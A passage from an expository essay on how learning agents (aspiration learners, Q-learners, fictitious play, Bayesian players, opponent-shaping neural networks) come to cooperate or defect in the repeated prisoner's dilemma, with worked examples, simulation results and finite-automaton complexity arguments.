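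Hauert and Stenull looked for a learner that would do better while still reacting only to its own payoffs. Their "Adaptor" keeps a running score, which each payoff moves by a fixed amount, and cooperates while the score stays within a middle band. A series of bad payoffs pushes the score out of one side of the band, and the player defects in self-defence. A series of very good payoffs can push it out of the other side, and the player then defects to exploit an opponent that doesn't retaliate. Hauert and Stenull found suitable amounts by simulating natural selection among Adaptors with random settings. Only those whose score hardly moved after mutual cooperation came close to earning 3 a round against each other. The winner for short games averaged 2.97 against copies of itself and 0.92 against a constant defector, which averaged 1.32. Learning from payoffs can therefore combine cooperation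 with self-protection, although much of the learning here had already happened through selection over a vast number of generations. The same Adaptor did worse in games of more than about 500 rounds, where an unlucky run of errors could lock two of them into mutual defection.

### How Q-learning works

Aspiration learners look back one round. A Q-learner also tries to estimate how each move affects later payoffs. If the player remembers one round, it can be in four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, only the player defected, or only the opponent defected. The player has two possible moves in each situation, so it keeps eight estimates. Each estimate, Q(s, a), is the discounted total the player expects to earn by making move a in situation s and then choosing the moves with the highest estimates. The player usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but occasionally explores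 by picking at random.

After each round, the player updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

new Q(s, a) = (1−α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one round's experience changes the estimate. The player has no model of the other player and no concept of a threat, so punishment affects its choices only through the value of the situation that a move leads to.

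Suppose two players have identical estimates, never explore, and start after a round of mutual defection. Let δ be 0.6 and α be 0.5. This α makes learning unrealistically fast but keeps the example short. After mutual defection, they value defecting at 4 and cooperating at 3.5. After mutual cooperation, they value defecting at 6.5 and cooperating at 6. They also prefer to defect after the other two outcomes, so their initial strategy is to always defect.

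| Round | Previous round | Both now | Payoff | Estimate that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defected | Defect | 1 | Defecting after mutual defection: 4 to 3.7 |
| 2 | Both defected | Defect | 1 | Defecting after mutual defection: 3.7 to 3.46 |
| 3 | Both defected | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperating after mutual defection: 3.5 to 5.2 |
| 4 | Both cooperated | Defect | 1 | Defecting after mutual cooperation: 6.5 to 5.31 |
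| 5 | Both defected | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperating after mutual defection: 5.2 to 5.9 |
| 6 | Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3 | Cooperating after mutual cooperation: 6 to 6.3 |

In round 1, for example, the new estimate is half of 4 plus half of 1 + 0.6 × 4, or 3.7. By round 3, both players have done badly enough by defecting that they try cooperating. In round 4, each defects to exploit the other's cooperation, so both get 1. From round 5 they cooperate permanently, and the last estimate in the table climbs towards 7.5, the value of cooperating forever. They still defect after a one-sided defection, so they have learned win-stay, lose-shift.

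### From constant defection to cooperation

In *Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) analysed this path in general. They proved that, without exploration, two such learners move from constant defection through win-shift, lose-shift to win-stay, lose-shift, in a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/α.

The theorem assumes that δ is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium and that the players' starting estimates are optimistic. In the example, the players must initially value cooperating after mutual defection at more than 2.5, the actual value of permanent defection. Otherwise their estimate for defecting never falls far enough for them to try cooperating. They must also value cooperating after mutual cooperation at more than 4.375, the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation,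 or they settle into that alternation. That estimate must be below 7.5, so that actual cooperation does not disappoint them. When Bertrand and colleagues violated any one of these conditions in simulations, the learners did not reach win-stay, lose-shift.

A second theorem covers learners who sometimes explore. If the learning rate and the chance of exploring are both small enough, then with high probability the learners reach either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift. Win-shift, lose-shift is cooperative only in a weak sense, since two players using it cooperate half the time.

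The proof also depends on self-play, meaning that each learner plays against a copy of itself. In the example, both players therefore always choose the same action, and neither ever receives 4 or 0, the payoffs from a one-sided defection. When each tries to exploit the other in round 4, it receives only 1 because its copy defects too. Since the players never experience a one-sided defection, their readiness to punish one comes from their starting estimates. With a little exploration, one player does sometimes defect alone and receive 4, but under the theorem's conditions such rounds are too rare to change the path of play.

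They also need to move together to leave mutual defection, because no change that a player makes alone can help against a constant defector. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated learners who change alone. Each player had a memory-one strategy and repeatedly considered a small random change to it, adopting the change only if it would have earned more against the other's current strategy. Pairs that started from constant defection never escaped. Of 100,000 pairs that started from random strategies, about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation and the overwhelming majority ended in mutual defection. Cooperation was hard in this game because a player gained as much by cheating as they lost in one round of mutual defection. It became more common as its benefits rose.

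Most pairs cooperated when one of the two learners was replaced, even though the other remained purely selfish. The replacement tried to raise the players' combined payoff when they were earning about the same, and to narrow the difference when they were not. It had to know the other player's payoffs as well as its own, so the result does not show that players who see only their own payoffs can come to cooperate.

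### Which strategies are stable under learning

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, identified the strategies at which learning could stop, but did not study how players would reach them. In their model, the players take turns learning the best reply to the other's strategy, which stays fixed in the meantime. A strategy is stable if it is the best reply to itself in every situation. Of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, exactly three are stable over a range of discount factors. Constant defection is stable at every discount factor, grim trigger above (T−R)/(T−P), and win-stay, lose-shift above (T−R)/(R−P). Equilibrium analysis gives the same thresholds.

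Tit for tat is not stable, because a learner facing it would learn to stop retaliating. After a one-sided defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns cheating each other and average 2 a round, while a player who cooperated instead would soon get back to 3. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that the three strategies remain stable when both players can learn strategies that depend on any fixed number of past rounds.

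The first version of Bertrand and colleagues' work seemed to disagree with Usui and Ueda, since it included constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift among the stable policies but left out grim trigger. The difference is mostly in how they defined grim trigger. Bertrand and colleagues described the naive form discussed earlier, which is not subgame perfect and has players ignore their own defections. Usui and Ueda used the standard form, in which players also respond to their own defections. Bertrand and colleagues' later conference version lists grim trigger as stable.

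Grim trigger can therefore be stable once players have learned it, but they may not learn it. To do so, they would have to keep cooperating while they were still experimenting, and under grim trigger a single experimental defection ends cooperation permanently.

### Simulated markets and simulated dilemmas

Interest in these questions grew out of a worry that if shops leave pricing to learning algorithms, the algorithms might learn to keep prices high without anyone having agreed to it. Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2020, using simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. According to *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), these firms often learned to charge collusive prices. When one firm undercut the other, average prices fell and then gradually rose again. That looks like a temporary punishment followed by forgiveness,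 but with many possible prices it is hard to say exactly what strategy an algorithm has learned.

A memory-one learner's strategy is easier to identify in the prisoner's dilemma, because it can be read directly from the learner's eight estimates. Kasberger and colleagues used payoffs of T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with three values of R and four discount factors. For each combination, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with the same basic settings as Calvano and colleagues. Training stopped when neither player's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds or the pair had played a billion rounds. They then recorded another 1,000 rounds. They compared the results with earlier laboratory data and new experiments with 240 people.

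| R | δ | Cooperation by Q-learners | Cooperation by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 39% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 31% | 68% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 66% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60% | 88% |

People cooperated more than the learners in all twelve combinations, and significantly more in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more when the reward or the discount factor was higher. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a correlation above 0.8 between the cooperation rates of simulated Q-learners and those of people in similar games. In those simulations, as in laboratory experiments, cooperation required more favorable conditions than the grim-trigger threshold, and also depended on the payoff from cooperating while the other player defects. Simulated learners therefore predict fairly well which games make cooperation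 easy, but they are a poor guide to how much people will cooperate.

In the games most favourable to cooperation, tit for tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's estimated strategies, but the algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger. They learned win-stay, lose-shift, some tit for tat and, surprisingly often, win-shift, lose-shift, which was their most common strategy when R was 48 and δ was at least 0.9. This explains why they cooperated only 60 to 66 per cent of the time in such a favourable game. Two players who both use win-shift, lose-shift are never in equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting when the other returned to cooperation. The strategy survived because the two learners' estimates happened to change in step and the learners then explored too little to discover the mistake. When they explored more, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common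 strategy in the favourable games.

When R was 32, however, 92 per cent of the heavily exploring learners always defected, even at δ = 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues find this notable because they count win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium there. It is not one by Usui and Ueda's condition, because cheating gains a player 18 and the single round of punishment takes away only 7, so no amount of patience makes cheating unprofitable. Grim trigger would be an equilibrium from δ = 0.72, but these learners do not find it. In games where the temptation is large compared with one round's punishment, permanent punishment can support cooperation in theory, but win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy through which these learners usually come to cooperate, cannot.

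The results changed again when Kasberger and colleagues put the learners in groups of ten and matched them with a new partner after each repeated game, as laboratory experiments do with people. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except when δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. Pairs who restarted with the same partner went on using the forgiving strategies, so restarting cannot fully explain the change. A more likely reason is that learners who meet many partners also meet defectors, and every attempt to restart cooperation with a defector lowers their payoff. Training also took longer in the larger groups, which may have contributed.

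### How much the simulations can tell us

Q-learning is slow, whereas people need only a few games. A hundred million rounds would take about 190 years at one price change a minute. That figure overstates the problem, because Kasberger and colleagues chose a very strict test of convergence to suit their slowest learners. Bertrand and colleagues often saw cooperation within 2,000 rounds when the starting estimates were favourable. A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation first. The results with changing partners would then be more relevant, because the algorithm would meet opponents it had not trained with.

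The researcher's choices also affect the outcome. In the game Bertrand and colleagues used for their main simulations, a player gained 0.2 by cheating and lost 1.6 in a round of mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium there from δ = 1/8, but even with δ set at 0.6, cooperation vanished when the players explored 20 per cent of the time. In the favourable games that Kasberger and colleagues ran, the share of constant defectors fell from about 70 per cent to about 20 per cent when the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.1. When δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40, more exploration raised cooperation above the human level, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but at δ = 0.9 and R = 40 it roughly halved cooperation. Starting estimates seem to matter less than the theorem suggests. Kasberger and colleagues found broadly the same strategies with several sets of starting estimates, and Schaefer's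 results held for optimistic and pessimistic ones, probably because exploration gradually overwrites them.

Knowing more about the current round can make learners less likely to cooperate. The Q-learners in most of these studies update only the estimate for the move they made. Kasberger and colleagues cite work by John Asker and colleagues on pricing algorithms that also update the estimates for moves they did not make. Prices then quickly fell to the level of the single-round equilibrium. A learner who works out what the other move would have earned, with the rival's behaviour held fixed, sees the advantage of undercutting in every round, just as a player who minimises external regret does.

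High prices or frequent cooperation do not by themselves show that learners have discovered punishment. Q-learners with no memory sometimes cooperate, although they cannot respond to a defection. Their payoff estimates can rise and fall together, so that both players periodically return to cooperation at the same time. To distinguish this from a working threat of punishment, researchers have to force one player to defect and watch how the other responds.

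The most serious objection is to self-play, in which a learner trains against a copy of itself. Bertrand and colleagues call this the major limitation of their analysis. They point to simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which separate learners kept changing strategies but still played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Kasberger and colleagues also trained separate learners, and many of their pairs cooperated. Cooperation can therefore emerge without copies, but it seems to require learners that have adapted to each other over a long time. It becomes rare when they play against strangers.

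## Does it help to model the other player?

A player who learns only from payoffs has to be punished before punishment can change their behavior, but a player who models the other could foresee the punishment and avoid triggering it. This works only if the model accounts for how the other player reacts to one's own moves, which the model in fictitious play does not.

### Fictitious play

A player using fictitious play predicts the other player's next move from how often that player has made each move so far. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, so it is the best reply to every prediction, and the player never cooperates.

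Suppose the player meets grim trigger, and starts as if it had already seen one cooperation and one defection.

| Round | Forecast of cooperation | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Other's actual move | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | Cooperate | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Defect | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | Defect | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.2 | 2.2 | Defect | 1 |

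The player earns 7 over these four rounds and could have earned 12. Its forecasts improve, since they fall towards zero and the other player keeps defecting. But the player never connects the punishment with its own first move.

More patience would not help players who use fictitious play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, notes that fictitious play is equivalent to a model in which each player is certain that the other cooperates with a fixed probability in every round but doesn't know what that probability is. The equivalence holds at any discount factor, because such a player thinks its actions can't change what the other does later.

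The smallest useful improvement is to let the forecast depend on the player's own last move. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability a after the player cooperates and b after the player defects. Cooperating now lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the chance that the other player cooperates in the next round by a − b. The other player's cooperation is worth 3, so cooperating is worthwhile if 3δ(a − b) ≥ 1. Against tit for tat, a − b is 1 and δ must be at least 1/3. Against a player who cooperates 80 per cent of the time after cooperation and 30 per cent after defection, δ must be at least 2/3. Fictitious play assumes that a and b are equal, so under its forecast cooperating is not worthwhile at any δ.

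Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, simulated a player that estimates the probabilities a and b from the other's moves, in games of 700 rounds. The player copies these estimates, or cooperates somewhat less or somewhat more than they imply, rather than working out a best reply. The less cooperative version outperformed more opponents, while the more cooperative version did better when the benefit of cooperation was high relative to its cost. These opponents respond only to the previous round, so a mistake early in the game does no lasting damage.

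### Bayesian learning over strategies

A Bayesian player can consider opponents with longer memories. It starts with a probability for each strategy its opponent might be using and chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would produce the observed move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

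As before, a player believes that the other uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.6, the total payoffs are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the other defects** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 5.5 | 2.5 |

By the earlier condition, δ ≥ 1/(1+2p), cooperating first is worthwhile if p is at least 1/3. After one round, p rises to 1 if the other player cooperates and falls to 0 if they defect. Evidence is usually less clear. If a habitual defector cooperated by mistake one time in five, seeing cooperation would raise p from 0.5 only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

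The other player's first move is equally informative whether the player cooperates or defects, but a player who defected first can no longer use the information. With p = 0.2, the expected payoff is 3.1 for defecting and 2.7 for cooperating, so the player defects. If the other player cooperates in that round, the player learns that it faces grim trigger and has just set off the punishment. Defecting was the right choice given what the player knew, but it earns 2 less than cooperating would have.

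### The cost of testing an opponent

Grim trigger, tit for tat, win-stay/lose-shift and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves against a player who never defects, so that player can't tell them apart. Only a defection can separate them, but grim trigger never cooperates again after one.

At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation with a grim-trigger player yields a discounted total of 7.5, and a single test defection reduces this to at most 5.5. Testing tit for tat reduces the total less. The tester gets 4, then 0 for cooperating while tit for tat retaliates, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 6.7. But the tester has to know how to restore cooperation. Tit for tat returns to cooperation if the tester cooperates in the next round. Win-stay, lose-shift does so only if the tester defects a second time, because it cooperates after rounds in which the two moves matched. Neither response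 restores cooperation with grim trigger.

A player should therefore test the threat by defecting only if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose the other player cooperates unconditionally with probability r and otherwise plays grim trigger. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator forever is worth 10, so defecting is better if 10r + 5.5(1−r) > 7.5, or r > 4/9. A player who thinks r is below 4/9 should keep cooperating, and will never learn whether the other would have punished a defection. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation even when a player is not certain that the punishment would follow.

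Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On The Impossibility Of Learning To Cooperate With Adaptive Partner Strategies* that a learner cannot reliably learn to cooperate with partners who adapt to it unless it can make restrictive assumptions about how those partners behave.

### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players who don't know each other's strategies at the start can learn to predict the future course of the game accurately, and that their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result holds if the players' initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. Each player must also know its own payoffs, see every move and maximise its expected discounted payoff.

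The simplest way to satisfy the condition on beliefs is for each player to give the other's actual strategy some positive probability, however small, known as a "grain of truth". For example, suppose the other's strategy involves no randomness and the player gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Each time the other makes a move that the player thought at most 50 per cent likely, the probability of the true strategy at least doubles. It never falls, because the true strategy always fits the evidence. Since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, the player can be surprised in this way at most six times, even in an infinite game.

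However, the equilibrium need not be cooperative. For example, two players might both consider grim trigger and constant defection possible, again at δ = 0.6. They cooperate forever and earn 7.5 each if both start with p = 0.5, but defect forever and earn 2.5 each if both start with p = 0.2. If one starts with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.2, the first player loses the first round and both defect from then on. In all three cases, each player initially gave some probability to the other's actual strategy, predicts correctly from round 2 and has no reason to change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches the same conclusion in a prisoner's dilemma example, where Bayesian players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

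A player's forecasts can also be accurate while their model of the other player is wrong. Two players who always expect defection, and get it, may each be wrong about how the other would have responded to cooperation, and neither has a reason to find out.

In some games, learning does rule out certain equilibria. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) gives a counterexample, based on uncertainty about payoffs, in which patient rational learners cannot settle permanently into an equilibrium of the stage game. In games like this one, learning helps to select among the equilibria of the repeated game, but the example of the two pessimists above shows that this is not true in general.

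### Nachbar's objection

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that in many repeated games, players who hold suitably diverse beliefs and respond to them optimally each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

Nachbar's 1996 working paper of the same title illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses the coin, and gives some probability to each. An optimal plan is to watch the other's first move and then bet on seeing it again in every round. That plan is not one of the three strategies. If both players follow it,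 their moves stay fixed from round 2 and one of them loses every time. The loser saw one side of the coin in the first round and the other side in every round since. Of the three strategies, only coin tossing could produce this, so the loser sees no advantage in changing.

In Nachbar's general argument, every strategy a player might choose has what he calls an evil twin, a strategy for the opponent that makes the player's choice a bad one. A player who learned to predict the opponent's moves would realise this. If the players' beliefs are broad enough to include these twins, and they can learn to predict everything they consider possible, no strategy within that range can be optimal. Adding more complicated strategies doesn't help, because the best reply becomes more complicated too. Adding every possible strategy brings the best reply into range, but then players can't learn to predict them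 all, because for any forecasting method some strategy always makes the move forecast as less likely.

The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because it applies to games in which neither player has a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. Defection is such a move. The exemption is not very encouraging, since it comes from the fact that impatient players are right to defect whatever they believe about the other player.

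Patient players can still run into a similar problem. Suppose that δ = 0.6 and each player believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the other plays tit for tat and a 40 per cent chance that the other cooperates unconditionally. The best plan is to defect in the first round, then cooperate in the second while watching how the other reacts. From the third round, the player defects against an unconditional cooperator but keeps cooperating with a tit-for-tat player. This plan is worth 7.78, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation and 7.3 for constant defection. If both players adopt it, each sees the other defect in the first round. Both had considered that impossible, so they cannot use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs.

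Later work has weakened the objection but not removed it. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that many evil twins would also harm themselves. In a coordination game where both players get nothing if they choose the same option, a twin who always copies the other player's choice gets nothing. A player who expects the other to be rational does not need to predict such behaviour. Norman shows that if players only need to learn to predict optimal play, Bayesian learning can lead to equilibrium in many coordination games. The problem remains in matching pennies, where each player gains by defeating the other, and more widely when players are impatient.

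Another approach is to give up strict Bayesian updating. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players hold a hypothesis about the other's strategy, test it frequently against recent moves, and adopt a new one if it fails. They always play an almost optimal reply to their current hypothesis. Two players could continue in this way even after seeing a defection they had ruled out.

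*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) keeps Bayesian updating and constructs a set of strategies large enough to contain the best replies of players whose beliefs cover that set. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracle. Convergence still requires every player to know the game and that the others are Bayesian. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same idea to construct players who meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any infinitely repeated game, provided that they share an oracle. These results prove that the grain of truth is possible for a rich set of strategies, but they are less informative about real players, who would need some way to acquire such well-matched beliefs. An equilibrium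 reached this way could still be permanent defection.

### Extortion and opponent shaping

If the other player is also learning, a player can try to influence what it learns. William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way to do this in 2012. They showed that a player with a memory-one strategy can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other does.

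For example, suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after being cheated, 0.5 after cheating and 0 after mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, this player's average payoff always exceeds 1 by twice as much as the other player's does. Both average 1 if the other player always defects, but if the other player always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.29 and the other 2.14. A learner who keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more will therefore move towards full cooperation, even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit and earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

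Extortion works only on a player who gives in. Two players who both use it eventually defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. Each could do better by giving in, so the outcome may differ if both can still learn.

Opponent shaping means choosing actions to influence what the other player learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to raise its payoff as if the other player's strategy would stay the same. A LOLA learner also calculates how its own change would affect the other player's next learning step. It can therefore favor reciprocity because it teaches the other player to cooperate, even when reciprocating lowers its immediate payoff.

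Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, identify two weaknesses in methods of this type. Some require the learner to assume a particular learning rule for the other player, which is wrong if the other player is shaping too. Each then believes it is the more sophisticated of the two, as Nachbar says of players in fictitious play. Others avoid specifying the rule by letting the shaper learn over many of the other player's updates, but they need a fixed division between fast, naive learners and slow, strategic ones.

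### Training against varied opponents

Weis and colleagues tried to get the same effect without building in either assumption. They trained small neural networks to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, in games of 100 rounds. Each network could use the full history of the current game. It played half of its games against another learning network and half against opponents with fixed memory-one strategies, which had randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The networks received no information about which kind of opponent they faced.

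This arrangement produces learning at two speeds. Within a game, a network can use the other player's moves to work out how best to respond, without changing its internal settings. This is called in-context learning. Between games, training changes those settings. A network can thus be a naive learner during a game and an opponent shaper over the course of training.

The researchers used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes moves more likely if they lead to better results than expected. The second method, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the whole course of a game and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and compare possible moves. The researchers first trained these predictive networks on 200,000 games between random opponents, then trained them for 30 more phases with 20,000 new games in each.

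Networks trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then removed parts of the design to see which were necessary. The networks ended in mutual defection when they trained only against other learners, and also when they trained against the full mixture but received a description of the opponent at the start of each game. A network given this description has no need to identify its opponent during the game, so it never develops the adaptability that another network could influence.

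Weis and colleagues also tested each step of their explanation separately, as follows.

1. They trained a network only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent and adopt the best response within a single game.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, using the first one's adaptability to draw it into cooperating on unfair terms. It earned about 0.9 a round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with A2C, where mutual cooperation would have given 1.
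3. They let two extortioners train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during their games, and training then reinforced the change.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Those networks also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The experiment is good evidence that modelling the other player can lead selfish learners to cooperate, and the failed variants make the explanation more convincing. But the result depends heavily on the conditions. Cooperation disappeared when the networks knew whom they were playing, as players in long relationships usually do. The games also had a fixed length. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable learner might discover that defecting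 in the last round is safe, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

Weis and colleagues suggest that with further training, large AI models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models already adapt in context and train on varied material. Their experiment did not examine how language models play without that training. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, predictive learners have stable points, where no small adjustment would improve any learner's predictions of the play they jointly produce. Mutual defection can be one of these points, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also allows it.

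## How much must each player remember and work out?

A player using grim trigger needs to know only whether anyone has defected, while a Bayesian player who considers many strategies needs a record of every move and has to judge how well each strategy fits it. Game theorists compare these demands by writing each strategy as a finite automaton, an imaginary machine that is always in one of a limited number of states.

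### Strategies as machines

An automaton has a set of states, a starting state, a rule that assigns a move to each state, and a rule that determines the next state after each round. Grim trigger needs two states. The player starts in a friendly state and cooperates until someone defects, then moves to a punishing state and defects forever. This requires one bit of memory, which records whether anyone has defected.

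Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift also need one state for cooperating and one for defecting. Unlike grim trigger, they can return to the cooperating state. Constant defection needs one state, while a strategy that punishes for three rounds and then forgives needs four.

*Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (1988) justifies counting states by showing that the smallest machine that can play a strategy has one state for each different strategy it can turn into during the game. After any history, grim trigger continues as either grim trigger or constant defection, so it needs two states.

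The number of states measures the memory needed to produce a player's behaviour, which can be much less than the player's reasoning uses. A player using fictitious play keeps a count that grows forever, but always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so a one-state machine would behave identically. A Bayesian player who thinks the other uses either grim trigger or constant defection, and is optimistic enough to start by cooperating, behaves just like a grim-trigger player.

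The player can't use this shortcut when the evidence is less clear. In the earlier example, where a habitual defector cooperates by mistake one time in five, the player's confidence that it faces grim trigger rises from 83 per cent after one cooperation to 96 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. No finite set of states can represent every value this belief could take. With more candidate strategies, the order of the moves also matters, and the player may need to remember the whole history.

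A memory-one Q-learner falls between these extremes, since it stores eight estimates and the last round. Remembering two rounds raises the number of estimates to 32, and remembering three raises it to 128. The learner must also visit each situation often enough to estimate it well.

### What players must know beforehand

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, distinguishes the effort of following a rule from the effort of working out which rule is best. Grim trigger takes very little effort to follow, but the players have to settle a lot before they start.

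Players need the same definition of a defection. Suppose two shops are keeping prices high and one introduces a loyalty card. If only its rival considers this a price cut, the rival starts punishing, and the first shop sees what looks like an unprovoked price war. A grim-trigger player keeps only one bit of memory, whether anyone has defected, and can't use it to record that a case was doubtful, so a disagreement over the definition can end cooperation permanently.

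Each player must also believe that the other will carry out the threat and judge that δ is high enough. Patient players need less trust, as shown earlier, so rough estimates are enough for very patient ones. But to predict whether the other will keep cooperating, a player needs some idea of the other's payoffs and patience as well as its own.

Learners who rely on their own payoffs need little of this. Win-stay, lose-shift needs only a target payoff between 1 and 3. A Q-learner needs no information about the other player's payoffs, patience or strategy, although whoever sets it up must choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and δ. It doesn't have to see the other player's move in this game, because each of the four outcomes gives it a different payoff. Its main drawback is how long it takes to learn. In the simulations described earlier, learners needed from about 2,000 rounds to well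 over 100 million.

| | Memory during play | Knowledge beforehand | Observation | Inference during play | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | One bit | Shared definition of defection, belief in the threat, high enough δ | Any defection by either player | None | None |
| **Tit for tat** | One bit | Shared definition of defection, belief that the other will reciprocate, high enough δ | Other's last move | None | None |
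| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | One bit | Target payoff | Own last payoff | None | None |
| **Memory-one Q-learner** | Eight estimates and the last round | δ, learning rate, exploration rate | Own payoffs and both players' last moves | Update one estimate per round | Thousands to many millions of rounds |
| **Bayesian learner** | Up to the whole history | Own payoffs, δ, beliefs that allow for the other's actual strategy | Every move | Update the probability of every strategy and find the best plan | One round in the simplest cases, many in others |

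The grain-of-truth problem makes the Bayesian learner's starting beliefs the hardest item to supply. Grim trigger suits relationships in which the players can define a defection clearly but will not meet often enough to learn by trial and error. Q-learning suits the opposite case, where there are many rounds and early mistakes do little harm.

### When players pay to keep a threat

Rubinstein also asked what happens if players have a slight preference for simple strategies. Each player chooses an automaton, caring first about average payoff and only then about using as few states as possible.

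This preference is enough to make grim trigger unstable. If both players use grim trigger, they cooperate forever and neither ever enters the punishing state. Either could therefore remove that state, cooperate unconditionally and still earn 3 a round. But once one player does so, the other can defect forever and earn 4 a round. Tit for tat is unstable for the same reason.

Even a tiny cost per state is enough to make a player drop the punishing state, because a state that is never used is worth nothing. Occasional mistakes would change this. Suppose δ is 0.9 and there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that someone defects by accident and sets off the punishment. A player without a punishing state would then keep cooperating with a permanent defector and get 0 a round instead of 1. Avoiding this is worth about 0.83 in discounted payoff at the start of the game, so a player would keep the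 state if its total cost were lower. The argument against grim trigger is therefore strongest where players almost never have to use the punishment. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out which equilibria remain when players prefer simpler strategies. Players can still cooperate fully in the long run, but they have to use the punishment first. *Complexity Considerations*, a chapter of Rubinstein's 1998 textbook, gives a two-state example. Both players start by defecting, then cooperate, and return to the starting state if the other defects. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the starting state "Showoff" because the players use it to prove that they can punish, and only then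 cooperate.

Neither player can now use a machine with fewer states without losing payoff. Against this machine, a player who always cooperated would get 0 forever, since the machine leaves its starting state only after the other player defects. A player who always defected would alternate between 1 and 4 and average 2.5. The opening round of mutual defection reduces payoffs fairly little. At δ = 0.9, each player's total is 28, compared with 30 for cooperating from the start.

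The machine is win-stay, lose-shift with an opening defection, so it needs the same δ of about 1/2. An opening defection does not work for grim trigger, because its punishment is permanent and a player who started in the punishing state would never go on to cooperate. Complexity costs therefore favour forgiving strategies even when nobody makes mistakes.

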